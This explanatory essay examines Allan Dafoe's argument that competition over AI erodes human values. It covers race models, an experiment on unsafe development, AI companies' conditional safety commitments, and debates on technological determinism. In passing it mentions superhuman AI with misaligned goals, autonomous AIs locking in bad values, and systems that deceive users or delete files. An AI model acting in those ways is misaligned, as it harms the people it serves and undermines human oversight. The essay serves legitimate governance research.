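# Allan Dafoe's Argument That Competition Over AI Erodes Human Values

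## What Dafoe means by value erosion

Value erosion is the gradual loss of things people care about because keeping them makes it harder to compete. The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term for a risk he sees in advanced AI. Companies and countries that compete hard over the technology may give up one valued thing after another to keep pace, even if no AI system is misused or malfunctions. The idea belongs to AI governance, the study of the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI.

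Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization that began at the University of Oxford, and was its first director. He is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, according to GovAI's *Team* page. Earlier, as a professor at Yale, he studied the causes of peace between liberal states, and reputation and honor as motives for war, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* biography. His research on war is relevant here because he regards rivalry between great powers as the hardest kind of competition to restrain.

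### Three statements, 2018 to 2022

Dafoe set out value erosion in three texts, all with the main title *AI Governance*. It takes up one bullet point in a research agenda, one paragraph in an essay and about a page in a handbook chapter. The wording differs between the texts, and some of the differences change the claim.

Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), lists four sources of catastrophic risk. AI-enabled surveillance and manipulation could make totalitarian rule robust. AI could upset the military balance and cause a war between great powers. Developers could build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values. The fourth source is value erosion, which could happen "even if we escape the previous three acute risks". Each actor "repeatedly confronts a steep trade-off" between its final goals, which it values for their own sake, and the instrumental goal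 of adapting to the competition to gain wealth and power. In a footnote, Dafoe thanks Daniel Dewey, another AI risk researcher, for suggesting this clear statement of the risks.

Suppose a country wants its citizens to live freely, and wants a strong army only to protect that freedom. The trade-off is steep if a small gain in freedom means a large loss of military strength. It matters just as much that the trade-off recurs. If the country gives up some freedom this year to keep up with its rivals, it will face the same choice next year against rivals who have done the same, and it may never get to enjoy the freedom its army was meant to protect.

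Dafoe describes all four risks as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those responsible for them. The description fits a misaligned AI better than it fits value erosion, where an actor that gives up a value to perform better also loses something of its own. The actor still puts pressure on its rivals, because its better performance raises the standard they have to meet.

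In his essay *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) arrived at value erosion by generalizing a more familiar worry, that developers in a high-stakes race have a reason to cut corners on safety. He argued that when competition is intense, decision makers have the same reason to sacrifice "any human value" that trades off against competitive performance. He added that in the long run, competition could spread "forms of life (countries, companies, autonomous AIs)" which lock in bad values, entrenching them so deeply that people can hardly change them. He cited Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano and Robin Hanson for earlier versions of the idea.

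In the essay, Dafoe placed value erosion among the dangers that are easier to see if one pictures AI as a large and varied population of systems, or as a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity. Seen either way, quite ordinary AI could erode human values if it changes what it takes to compete, so the essay's version does not depend on a single superintelligent machine.

The 2020 wording also changes whose values count. The agenda defines erosion by the actor's own final goals, so a firm that wants only profit loses nothing by adapting. The essay defines it by human value in general, and so counts a loss of privacy even if the firm responsible never cared about privacy. This makes the claim much broader, but also harder to assess, because someone has to decide which values to include.

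Dafoe's May 2022 chapter "AI Governance" opens *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. In it he again broadened the standard for judging erosion, arguing that ungoverned military and economic competition could pull the future toward "what is most adaptive within this competitive ecosystem" and away from what is good "for humanity, or in any other sense". He tied the idea closely to great-power rivalry. To the objection that the long-run trends of history have favored humanity, he replied that those trends may have depended on the economic value of human labor, which AI could reduce. He ended by suggesting that "perhaps" increasingly powerful technology and great-power competition cannot ultimately coexist with human flourishing. This conclusion is far stronger than any he drew from the idea in 2018, though he acknowledged that the mechanisms need much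 more work.

### Harm without a culprit

In the chapter, Dafoe calls the danger from a race a structural risk, a term that comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's earlier article *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that analysts tended to sort harms from AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses a system unethically, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In both cases, one can point to somebody who might have prevented the harm by being better motivated or more careful.

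Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked how the risk would change if one person had acted differently. They argued that in many situations it would stay about the same, because the incentives and circumstances would push the next person toward the same act, and this makes the risk structural. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

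Dafoe illustrated the point with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to blame any of these on the negligence or ill will of one person or group. Strategic bombers are an odd example because air forces bought them to cause destruction, but they still fit the test about the single actor. If one air force had declined to build them, the others would have had at least as much reason to continue.

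A single event can belong to more than one of the three categories. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

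In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used blame to distinguish accidents from structural problems. He wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Yet Dafoe names the 737 MAX as an example of a commercial race in which the pressure for profit appears to have led a firm to take excessive risks. The crashes can fit both descriptions, because a company can deserve blame for giving way to a pressure that would have pushed its rivals in the same direction. Someone who calls value erosion structural is predicting that replacing the people in charge would not help much, and can still blame them.

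### His present-day examples

Dafoe says only that his examples "could" be cases of value erosion, and his lists vary. In 2020 he named non-monopolistic markets, privacy and relative equality. Early in the 2022 chapter he lists sustainability, decentralized technological development, privacy and equality, and near the end he lists optimally competitive markets, privacy and relative equality. Apart from one anecdote about Facebook, he does not explain how competition erodes any of them. A convincing example needs a declining value, identifiable competitors, and some reason to think the value would have fared better if they had competed less.

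Privacy, meaning people's control over what others know about them, is on every list. The most likely competitors are companies that earn money from personal data, and a company that refuses to collect it may lose business to one that does. But in 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe named a different cause, which is that AI may make data easier to collect, distribute and monetize. A monopolist would profit from that too. Governments also intrude on privacy, and at home they have no rival state to keep up with. In the chapter, Dafoe explains state surveillance mainly by the new opportunities for political control that AI gives authorities. Competition probably speeds up the loss of privacy, but it is doubtful that competition is the main cause.

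The loss of equality only partly fits Dafoe's idea. Firms compete on cost, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that AI may make it more attractive to replace workers with capital. Any firm that wants to save money has this motive, even without competitors, though a firm in a crowded market can less easily afford to keep staff out of kindness. Countries also compete, and a government that taxes capital heavily to pay for redistribution may fear that investors will leave for a country with lower taxes. This second mechanism fully fits Dafoe's idea, because a government that wants more equality might hold back due to competition from other countries.

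Non-monopolistic markets make sense as an example of a value eroded by competition only if two contests are going on at once. Within a country, firms compete for customers, and one of them may win outright, which ends the competition and leaves a monopoly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute this to increasing returns to scale, a property of the technology that favors big companies. Between countries, governments compete for wealth and power, and a government may tolerate a monopoly at home because it wants a company strong enough to compete abroad. Only in the contest between countries does anyone give up a value (open markets) to keep up with a rival.

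The Facebook anecdote is about that contest. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had talking points ready for an appearance before Congress in case somebody proposed breaking up the company. Dafoe reports that Zuckerberg planned to reply that a breakup would undermine a key American asset and "strengthen Chinese companies". The value at risk is a competitive home market, and the competitors are the United States and China. The anecdote is weak evidence, because Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in the conclusion and a prepared answer cannot show that any official held back from enforcing competition law because of China. It does show that Zuckerberg thought the argument would persuade legislators.

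Sustainability is probably the best of the examples, though it appears only in the first of the chapter's lists. A manufacturer that pays for cleaner production has higher costs than one that does not, the damage from dirtier production falls largely on outsiders, and production may move out of a country that imposes strict rules. Dafoe does not develop this example. As he presents them, the examples illustrate the idea more than they support it, and none is specifically about AI.

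### Sacrifice and selection

The term covers two processes that can occur separately. In one, pressure leads an actor to give up a value it holds. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describing this kind of choice. He thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed".

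In the other process, a value can erode without anyone changing their mind. Actors who don't care about the value grow faster than those who do, and in time they make up most of the population. Dafoe quotes a sentence of this form by LaPointe and Levin, who write that military powers in the next century will have "superior autonomous capabilities, or they will not be ...". They don't predict that any particular state will abandon its scruples, since a state may keep them and cease to be a superpower.

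The 2018 statement is only about sacrifice. The 2020 statement adds selection, in the form of the spread of forms of life that lock in bad values, and the 2022 phrase "most adaptive" could refer to either process. The difference matters in practice because actors who have sacrificed something they still care about should welcome an agreement that lets them all have it back. After a long period of selection, there may be no such actors left, or none with enough power to matter, which is how a temporary loss could become locked in.

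### The argument in four premises

Dafoe does not lay his argument out in steps. The following is a reconstruction from the three texts.

1. Keeping a value costs competitive performance.
2. Competitors who pay that cost lose ground or give in, again and again.
3. What wins the competition differs from what is good.
4. The competitors cannot agree to stop.

If all four hold, competition will wear away things that people value, and the loss may become permanent.

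Making an AI system safer can make it slower to build, more expensive or less capable. Premise 1 extends this safety-performance trade-off to everything else people care about. It cannot be true of every value at all times, because much of what people value also helps them compete. Dafoe accepts this when he answers the objection from history, arguing that industrial and knowledge economies made educated, free workers especially productive, so national power came to depend on having them. The premise applies to whatever part of a value hinders people in competing more than it helps them, and new technology can change how large that part is.

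The second premise depends on how intense the competition is. A company far ahead of its rivals can keep a principle that slows it down for years, and so can a company whose principle barely slows it down. This is why the 2018 statement says that actors "repeatedly" face "steep" trade-offs, though Dafoe doesn't measure there how steep they are.

Premise 3 matters more in the later texts than in the first. In the first, an actor who gives up its own final goals loses something by its own standard, whatever one thinks of those goals. The later texts use human value or goodness in general as the standard, and by that standard the first two premises establish only that some values will give way to others. The third premise is needed to rule out the possibility that the winning values are better, or no worse.

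The fourth is the one Dafoe's background in international relations best equips him to defend. Inside a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can bind all the competitors at once. Great powers compete under what his field calls anarchy, meaning that no authority above the states can make and enforce rules. Dafoe writes that global institutions could "in principle" govern these externalities, but he lists obstacles that include uncertainty, fast-changing technology, unequal interests and above all great-power rivalry. "Cannot agree" should therefore be read as a forecast that the competitors will probably fail to agree. He is unsure whether the slowness of the process makes agreement more or less likely. A gradual loss leaves more time to notice it and coordinate than a sudden catastrophe would, but it may also never alarm enough people at any one moment to make them act.

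## Why a race leads developers and states to give up safety

Researchers have studied premise 1, that keeping a value reduces competitive performance, more closely for safety than for any other value. Safety is also the case Dafoe generalizes from.

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe defines a technology race as a contest in which being ahead of rivals brings large gains. Racers have a strong incentive to trade other things, including safety, transparency, accountability and democracy, for a better chance of getting ahead. He worries most about caution. He writes that a high degree of caution before deploying powerful systems may be close to "a necessary and sufficient condition" for AI safety, but racers have a reason to be less cautious than they should be. He does not claim that avoiding a race would be enough to make AI safe, or that a race must end in disaster.

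The values on his list can also conflict. Dafoe notes that if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading, which reduces transparency. He asks whether close races are more dangerous but leaves the question open.

### How a lead buys safety

Dafoe cites the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) on this point. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

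Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To win instead, the follower has to set its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or more simply, s > Δ/e.

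So the leader can hold its position only if its safety is at most Δ/e, or at most 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result without showing the steps.

With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 raises its safety to 0.75. If the teams are level, neither takes any precautions. The leader would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone, and it gives up precautions only because the follower would otherwise win with even less safety.

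Adding teams can also raise the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.8, the paper's formulas give a 75% chance of disaster with two teams and 87.5% with five. Information can increase the danger too, since the chance for two teams falls to 62.5% if they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualify this result in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, finding that learning about a rival's capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, since states may discover that they are far apart in capability.

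Armstrong and colleagues assume premise 1 when they subtract safety from capability, so their model cannot test it. They calculate how much safety the teams would give up if the premise were true. They also find that the risk falls when skill matters much more than risk-taking, so the size of the risk depends largely on how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions.

### How much risk rational rivals would accept

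In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe roughly estimated how much risk a leader should be willing to accept in a race between two great powers. He used the war of attrition, a game in which two players accept growing risks or losses until one concedes, as in an auction where the loser also pays. Citing a game theory textbook, he wrote that if both players are rational and understand the game, each typically expects to give up a third of the average value of the prize. He then imagined a leader for whom winning would be as great an improvement on the status quo as the status quo is on nuclear war. He concluded that such a leader should be willing to race "up to a 33% chance of nuclear war".

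A simple case shows where the third comes from. Suppose the prize is worth between 0 and 1 to each of two players, with every amount equally likely, and each player knows only its own amount. By a standard result in auction theory, the two players together give up, on average, as much as the prize is worth to the player who values it less. The lower value averages 1/3, so each player gives up 1/6 on average, which is a third of the prize's average value of 1/2.

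"Up to" is misleading because the third is an average, not a maximum. In the same example, a player who values the prize at 0.5 will hold out until it has lost about 0.19, while one who values it at 0.9 will hold out until it has lost about 1.4, more than the prize is worth to it. This can be rational because the player cannot recover its past losses and only has to decide whether to risk losing a little more for the chance that its rival is about to give up. The estimate also depends heavily on the size of the prize. If winning were worth a tenth as much, the average risk would be about 3%.

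Dafoe expects real races to be worse. Leaders may be meeting the game for the first time, and he recalls a joke among economists that the quick way to raise $100 is to auction $10 in this way. They may be overconfident, care about winning for its own sake, or fear for their honor or their regime if they back down. If outsiders cannot easily judge safety, each side may come to believe that it is more careful than its rival, and take more risks to match recklessness that is partly imagined. These are good reasons to think that one third is too low for some races, though he doesn't estimate by how much. Some mistakes would lower the figure instead, since a leader who overestimates the danger will concede early.

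In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology at the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. Either firm can stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will advance the technology. If each finds out only after a very long delay, it can be rational for both to race until disaster strikes.

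Competition causes only part of this risk. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a monopolist would also push the technology forward for a while, because it would accept some danger in exchange for the extra profit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise separates the part of the incentive that comes from the contest from the part that comes from discounting the future, which a firm with no rivals would still do. Evidence that a company takes risks is therefore not enough to show that a race made it do so.

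### Whether safer technology makes a race safer

Dafoe's own formal work suggests that trying to escape the trade-off through research that makes safety easier to achieve can backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing to be first to use a dangerous technology. As the states learn more about it, each can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

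Stafford and colleagues give a historical example of such a choice. President Eisenhower delegated authority to use nuclear weapons to American commanders in Europe so that they could stop a Soviet invasion even if they lost contact with him. He knew this made it more likely that somebody would start a nuclear war by mistake, but he accepted that risk for the sake of military performance.

In the model, safety research makes any given version of the technology less dangerous, but it also encourages states to use powerful versions they would otherwise have avoided. Economists call this risk compensation, and it can be strong enough to raise the total risk. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. Hostile states reach that level sooner because they are willing to use a powerful version while it is still quite dangerous.

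Stafford and colleagues also address the question Dafoe left open about close races. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard holds back, and the risk rises if it catches up, as in Armstrong's model. But a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy will cut corners to have a chance of winning. The risk then falls if it catches up, so a small lead can be more dangerous than none.

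GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets readers try a related model by Trager, Dafoe and three co-authors. It models the effects of a breakthrough that lets everyone align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research is plausibly extremely important but may not be enough on its own.

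*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result. It models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology and risk disaster whenever the technology gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed, meaning that neither gains by slowing down alone. This can hold even if safety advances almost as fast as the technology. None of these models measures how strongly real developers respond to safer technology, so they show that risk compensation is possible but not that it is common.

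### More rivals, and rivals who fall behind

Governments can influence the number of competitors, for instance by allowing or blocking mergers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled how that number affects a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm in the model divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays the firm's AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed and the risk of doom rises.

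Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than that, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but it increases the risk if there are more.

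*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls such conditions the "suicide region" and finds that a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a high enough risk rules out a permanent race. The disagreement depends on whether a firm can make itself safer by holding back. A leading firm whose next step adds to the danger has a reason to wait, but the size of a disaster gives a firm no reason to wait if a rival will cause the same disaster anyway.

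These are all calculations about idealized firms, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, the players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but might suffer a setback and lose everything. A player who had always chosen unsafe development faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that chance.

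Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those with a maximum of 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict the choice. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people and found that the best predictor was the rival's last move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen it.

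The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect of a lead was slightly in the opposite direction.

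The experiment also had no comparison group playing without a rival, so it cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices. Unsafe development paid more in every round whatever the other player did, so it might also have tempted someone playing alone. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to everyone. The tendency to copy a rival's unsafe move does fit Dafoe's account, because such copying would spread one actor's corner-cutting to others.

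### What AI companies say they would do

Some company leaders describe their own position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, somebody asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would call for a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world. These answers are what one would expect from people who value safety but feel unable to give it more priority alone, although it is easy to promise restraint on a condition that nobody expects to be met.

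In 2025, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to weaken their commitments if rivals did not hold to similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

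Anthropic argued in its policy at the time that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to the danger by lowering its own safeguards. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind, where Dafoe works, wrote that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did.

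The argument that one company adds little to an existing danger is close to Dziuda's explanation of why firms race. Each company may be right that its own contribution is small, but the contributions can still add up to a large risk. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, though two companies could each believe that they are the more protective one. The clauses that permit weaker safeguards show that these companies expected competition to put pressure on their commitments, but not that any company has weakened its safeguards.

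### Whether the market rewards safety

The main objection to premise 1 is that customers want safe products. They do not want an AI system that deletes their files or deceives them, and a company that sells one may lose business or face lawsuits. If safety is part of performance, a race should produce more of it. This is true of much safety work, and Dafoe conceded in 2025 that the market already pays for much of the work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what people intend. But he answered that there may be other problems the market will not pay anyone to solve in time.

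Companies can learn from frequent, small failures because customers complain and engineers fix the fault, but this market feedback comes too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Stafford and colleagues cite a forecast that the riskiest period will come immediately after AI makes something new possible, before anyone has had much chance to learn. A race encourages developers to deploy during that period.

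Customers also have little reason to pay for other people's safety. Stafford and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which they say, citing a whistleblower, knowingly used algorithms that promoted anger-provoking content in order to protect its market share. If this is true, the company gave its users something that held their attention, while much of the harm fell on society.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that AI companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. Its evidence includes some companies' publication of safety evaluations only after releasing the models, and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. The second example is weak by itself, because a company can close a team and continue the team's work elsewhere. The late publication is stronger evidence, because safety evaluations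 are meant to give warning before a dangerous model is in use.

Liability could give firms a reason to invest in safety that customers do not demand. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a penalty that falls only on the firm responsible for a catastrophe can deter it from racing, while the harm that everyone suffers does not. The penalty has to deter firms in advance, since nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that ordinary liability is probably not enough, because many firms probably see falling behind competitors as a greater threat to their survival than a rare and uncertain lawsuit. It proposes that governments require AI companies to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers would demand a minimum of safety from all of them.

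## How repeated competition selects some ways of living over others

A developer that loses one race can keep its principles and enter the next. Premise 2 therefore requires competition to recur until those who hold on to a value that puts them at a disadvantage either give it up or fall behind. Dafoe was working on this claim before he wrote about AI. His doctoral thesis was on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society whatever people intend.

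### Military and economic competition

Dafoe wanted to explain long-run trends that nobody seems to have chosen. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast on global problems, he mentioned the spread of farming, which probably left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. Such a trend is hard to explain if history is the sum of what people try to achieve.

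In 2015 Dafoe published his own explanation, military-economic adaptationism. On this theory, military and economic competition limits which technologies and ways of living can last, and selection happens at several levels. A few people can freely invent a new kind of art, but to spread it everywhere they need resources, so they have to compete economically. A society that prospers may still face a stronger army. In his thesis Dafoe put the natural environment above economic and military competition, because a society can beat its rivals and still ruin the land it lives on. The higher levels may not matter for decades or centuries, but they can undo whatever people chose at the lower ones.

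Societies usually change before they are defeated. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation, who pointed out that engineers test wings in a wind tunnel rather than build one plane after another and watch them crash. Similarly, a government may reform its army because it foresees losing a war, so competition can shape a country that is at peace. This makes the theory hard to test because, as Dafoe admits, one could equally credit such a reform to an ideology of military greatness.

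Dafoe argues that once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Opponents of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything, and he replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

As one example, Dafoe follows the historian Thomas Hughes in saying that Britain kept small local electricity systems, which suited its idea of democracy, until their cost became excessive in World War II. The date is wrong. Parliament set up a board to build a national grid in 1926, so the war did not force the change, though the high cost of local power may well have done so.

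### Japan and the gun

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. Japan had firearms at the start of this period, but by his account the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the country eventually lost the technology. The samurai stayed at the top of a feudal order, and Japan had little contact with the outside world.

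In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships to open the country to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He said he would return in a year with more ships. About 15 years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration. The new government sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry.

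Dafoe overstates how completely guns disappeared from Japan. The country stopped improving them as weapons of war, but farmers kept using them against boar and deer, and gunsmiths kept making some.

Japan's case still shows that a society can reject a useful military technology for about two centuries, and that outside force can end the refusal within a generation. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan could do this because it was an island and hard to invade. The shoguns had also ended the civil wars in which guns had been so useful, so Japan faced little military competition at home or from abroad for about as long as the refusal lasted.

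One case cannot show how often this happens. Dafoe looked for a society that had defied competition, and he chose one where the cause of the change was unusually clear. Choosing cases this way would miss a country that defied competition without suffering for it, which would be evidence against his argument. Japan is also an example of sacrifice rather than selection. It survived by changing, so its case is little evidence of whether more competitive societies replace less competitive ones.

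### Farmers, states and waves of technology

Farming is a better example of replacement. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a GovAI paper, Assadi describes how it probably spread. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew, and they tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. Assadi argues that most people would probably not have chosen this outcome, but nobody could choose, because Stone Age societies could not coordinate across the world.

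Competition may also favor some kinds of state over others. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, argued that sovereign states with fixed territories had an advantage over other forms of organization. They could rationalize their economies, for instance by standardizing weights and measures, and this went along with a greater capacity to wage war. In "Anarchy as Architect" (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe treat competitive pressure and technology as forces that shape how states organize themselves internally. If that is right, value erosion could reach a country's political institutions, including its citizens' freedoms, whenever a new technology changes which institutions compete best.

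Competitive pressure pushes states in different directions. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition produces larger but more decentralized empires where the density of the state system is low, and larger, more centralized states where it is high. Competition speeds up centralization only if rulers already have reasons to prefer direct rule. Predicting which values competition will erode therefore requires knowing a good deal about local conditions.

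The broadest statistical evidence comes from Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*. They followed the adoption of 20 major technologies, such as railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and established industries often lobby their governments to keep it out. Milner and Solstad reasoned that a government is more willing to overrule these industries when it fears attack or coercion by other states. They cite Stalin's 1931 warning that the Soviet Union would "go under" unless it caught up with the advanced countries in ten years.

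They expected this fear to be stronger when power is spread among several states than when a few hold most of it. They found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated, that changes in concentration had a "temporally causal effect" on adoption, and that policies to promote technology were related to concern about foreign competition.

This is good evidence that competition changes what governments do, though it is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The tens of thousands of observations of technology use all come from one international system, whose concentration can have risen and fallen only a few times in two centuries. Something else that happened in the same decades could explain part of the pattern. The study also measures what countries adopted but not what they gave up, and a government that overrules a railroad's competitors may not deprive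 its citizens of anything they care about.

### Historians who stress human choice

Most historians of technology would resist Dafoe's theory. Social construction dominates their field, according to *Technology and the Production of Difference*. Historians of this school explain a technology by the people who argued over it and the decisions they made. They point out, for example, that early designers had competing visions of the bicycle and that nothing guaranteed its present form. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into determinism without saying so, and much of Dafoe's evidence comes from military history. The objection is also moral, because people who call a technology inevitable may be excusing their own decision to build it.

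Dafoe answers that the two sides study different scales. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he says that scholars who study individual decisions tend to find that choice matters, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. Wars are rare in a person's daily life, but over long enough, nearly every society has faced one. He compares the dispute to one among scientists studying waves. Some have shown that wind makes ripples, and others that rocks make splashes. Both groups dismiss a colleague who says the moon raises the water, because the colleague cannot explain how.

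The analogy is partly fair, because a pattern can be real before anyone understands its cause. But the answer weakens Dafoe's argument about AI, because if choice matters most over short periods, it may matter a great deal in the years when companies and governments decide how to build and use advanced AI. Military-economic adaptationism would be more useful for explaining which of those decisions can last than which ones get made.

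Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, objects instead that determinists discard the evidence against them. He has collected cases of premodern societies that took unusual technological paths, such as Cahokia, a complex and powerful Native American society that had no writing. In *No True Scotland*, he argues that dismissing such societies as not "true" technological civilizations risks making the theory impossible to refute. He also sees survivorship bias in appeals to competitive fitness. We know most about the societies that won or left durable remains, and it is easy to assume that whatever they had in common was necessary for survival.

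Cahokia is only weak evidence against Dafoe's theory. It had no literate rivals nearby, so like Tokugawa Japan it could do without something that would have mattered elsewhere. Maas's harder cases for the theory are the peoples without central bureaucracies who lived beside empires for long periods and sometimes outlasted them. They faced strong competitors but did not come to resemble them. These cases suggest that competition can rule out some ways of living and leave several others viable, so a value that is a disadvantage in one way of living may survive in another.

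### Races, traps and value erosion

Readers often learn about this subject through the idea of the multipolar trap, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In a multipolar trap, many competitors each sacrifice a value to keep up, and all end up worse off than if none had done so.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off his filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The others have the same reason to switch off their filters, and if they all do, every farm is back to earning nothing.

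A technology race, a multipolar trap and value erosion overlap, but they differ in how the competition ends and in what it costs.

| | Is there a finish line? | Does anyone win? | What do people lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology race | Usually, when someone builds the technology | Yes, unless there is a disaster | Mainly safety |
| Multipolar trap | No | No, since all end worse off | Whatever they all sacrificed to keep up |
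| Value erosion | No | Sometimes, if one kind of actor displaces the rest | Anything that costs performance, and perhaps the actors who cared about it |

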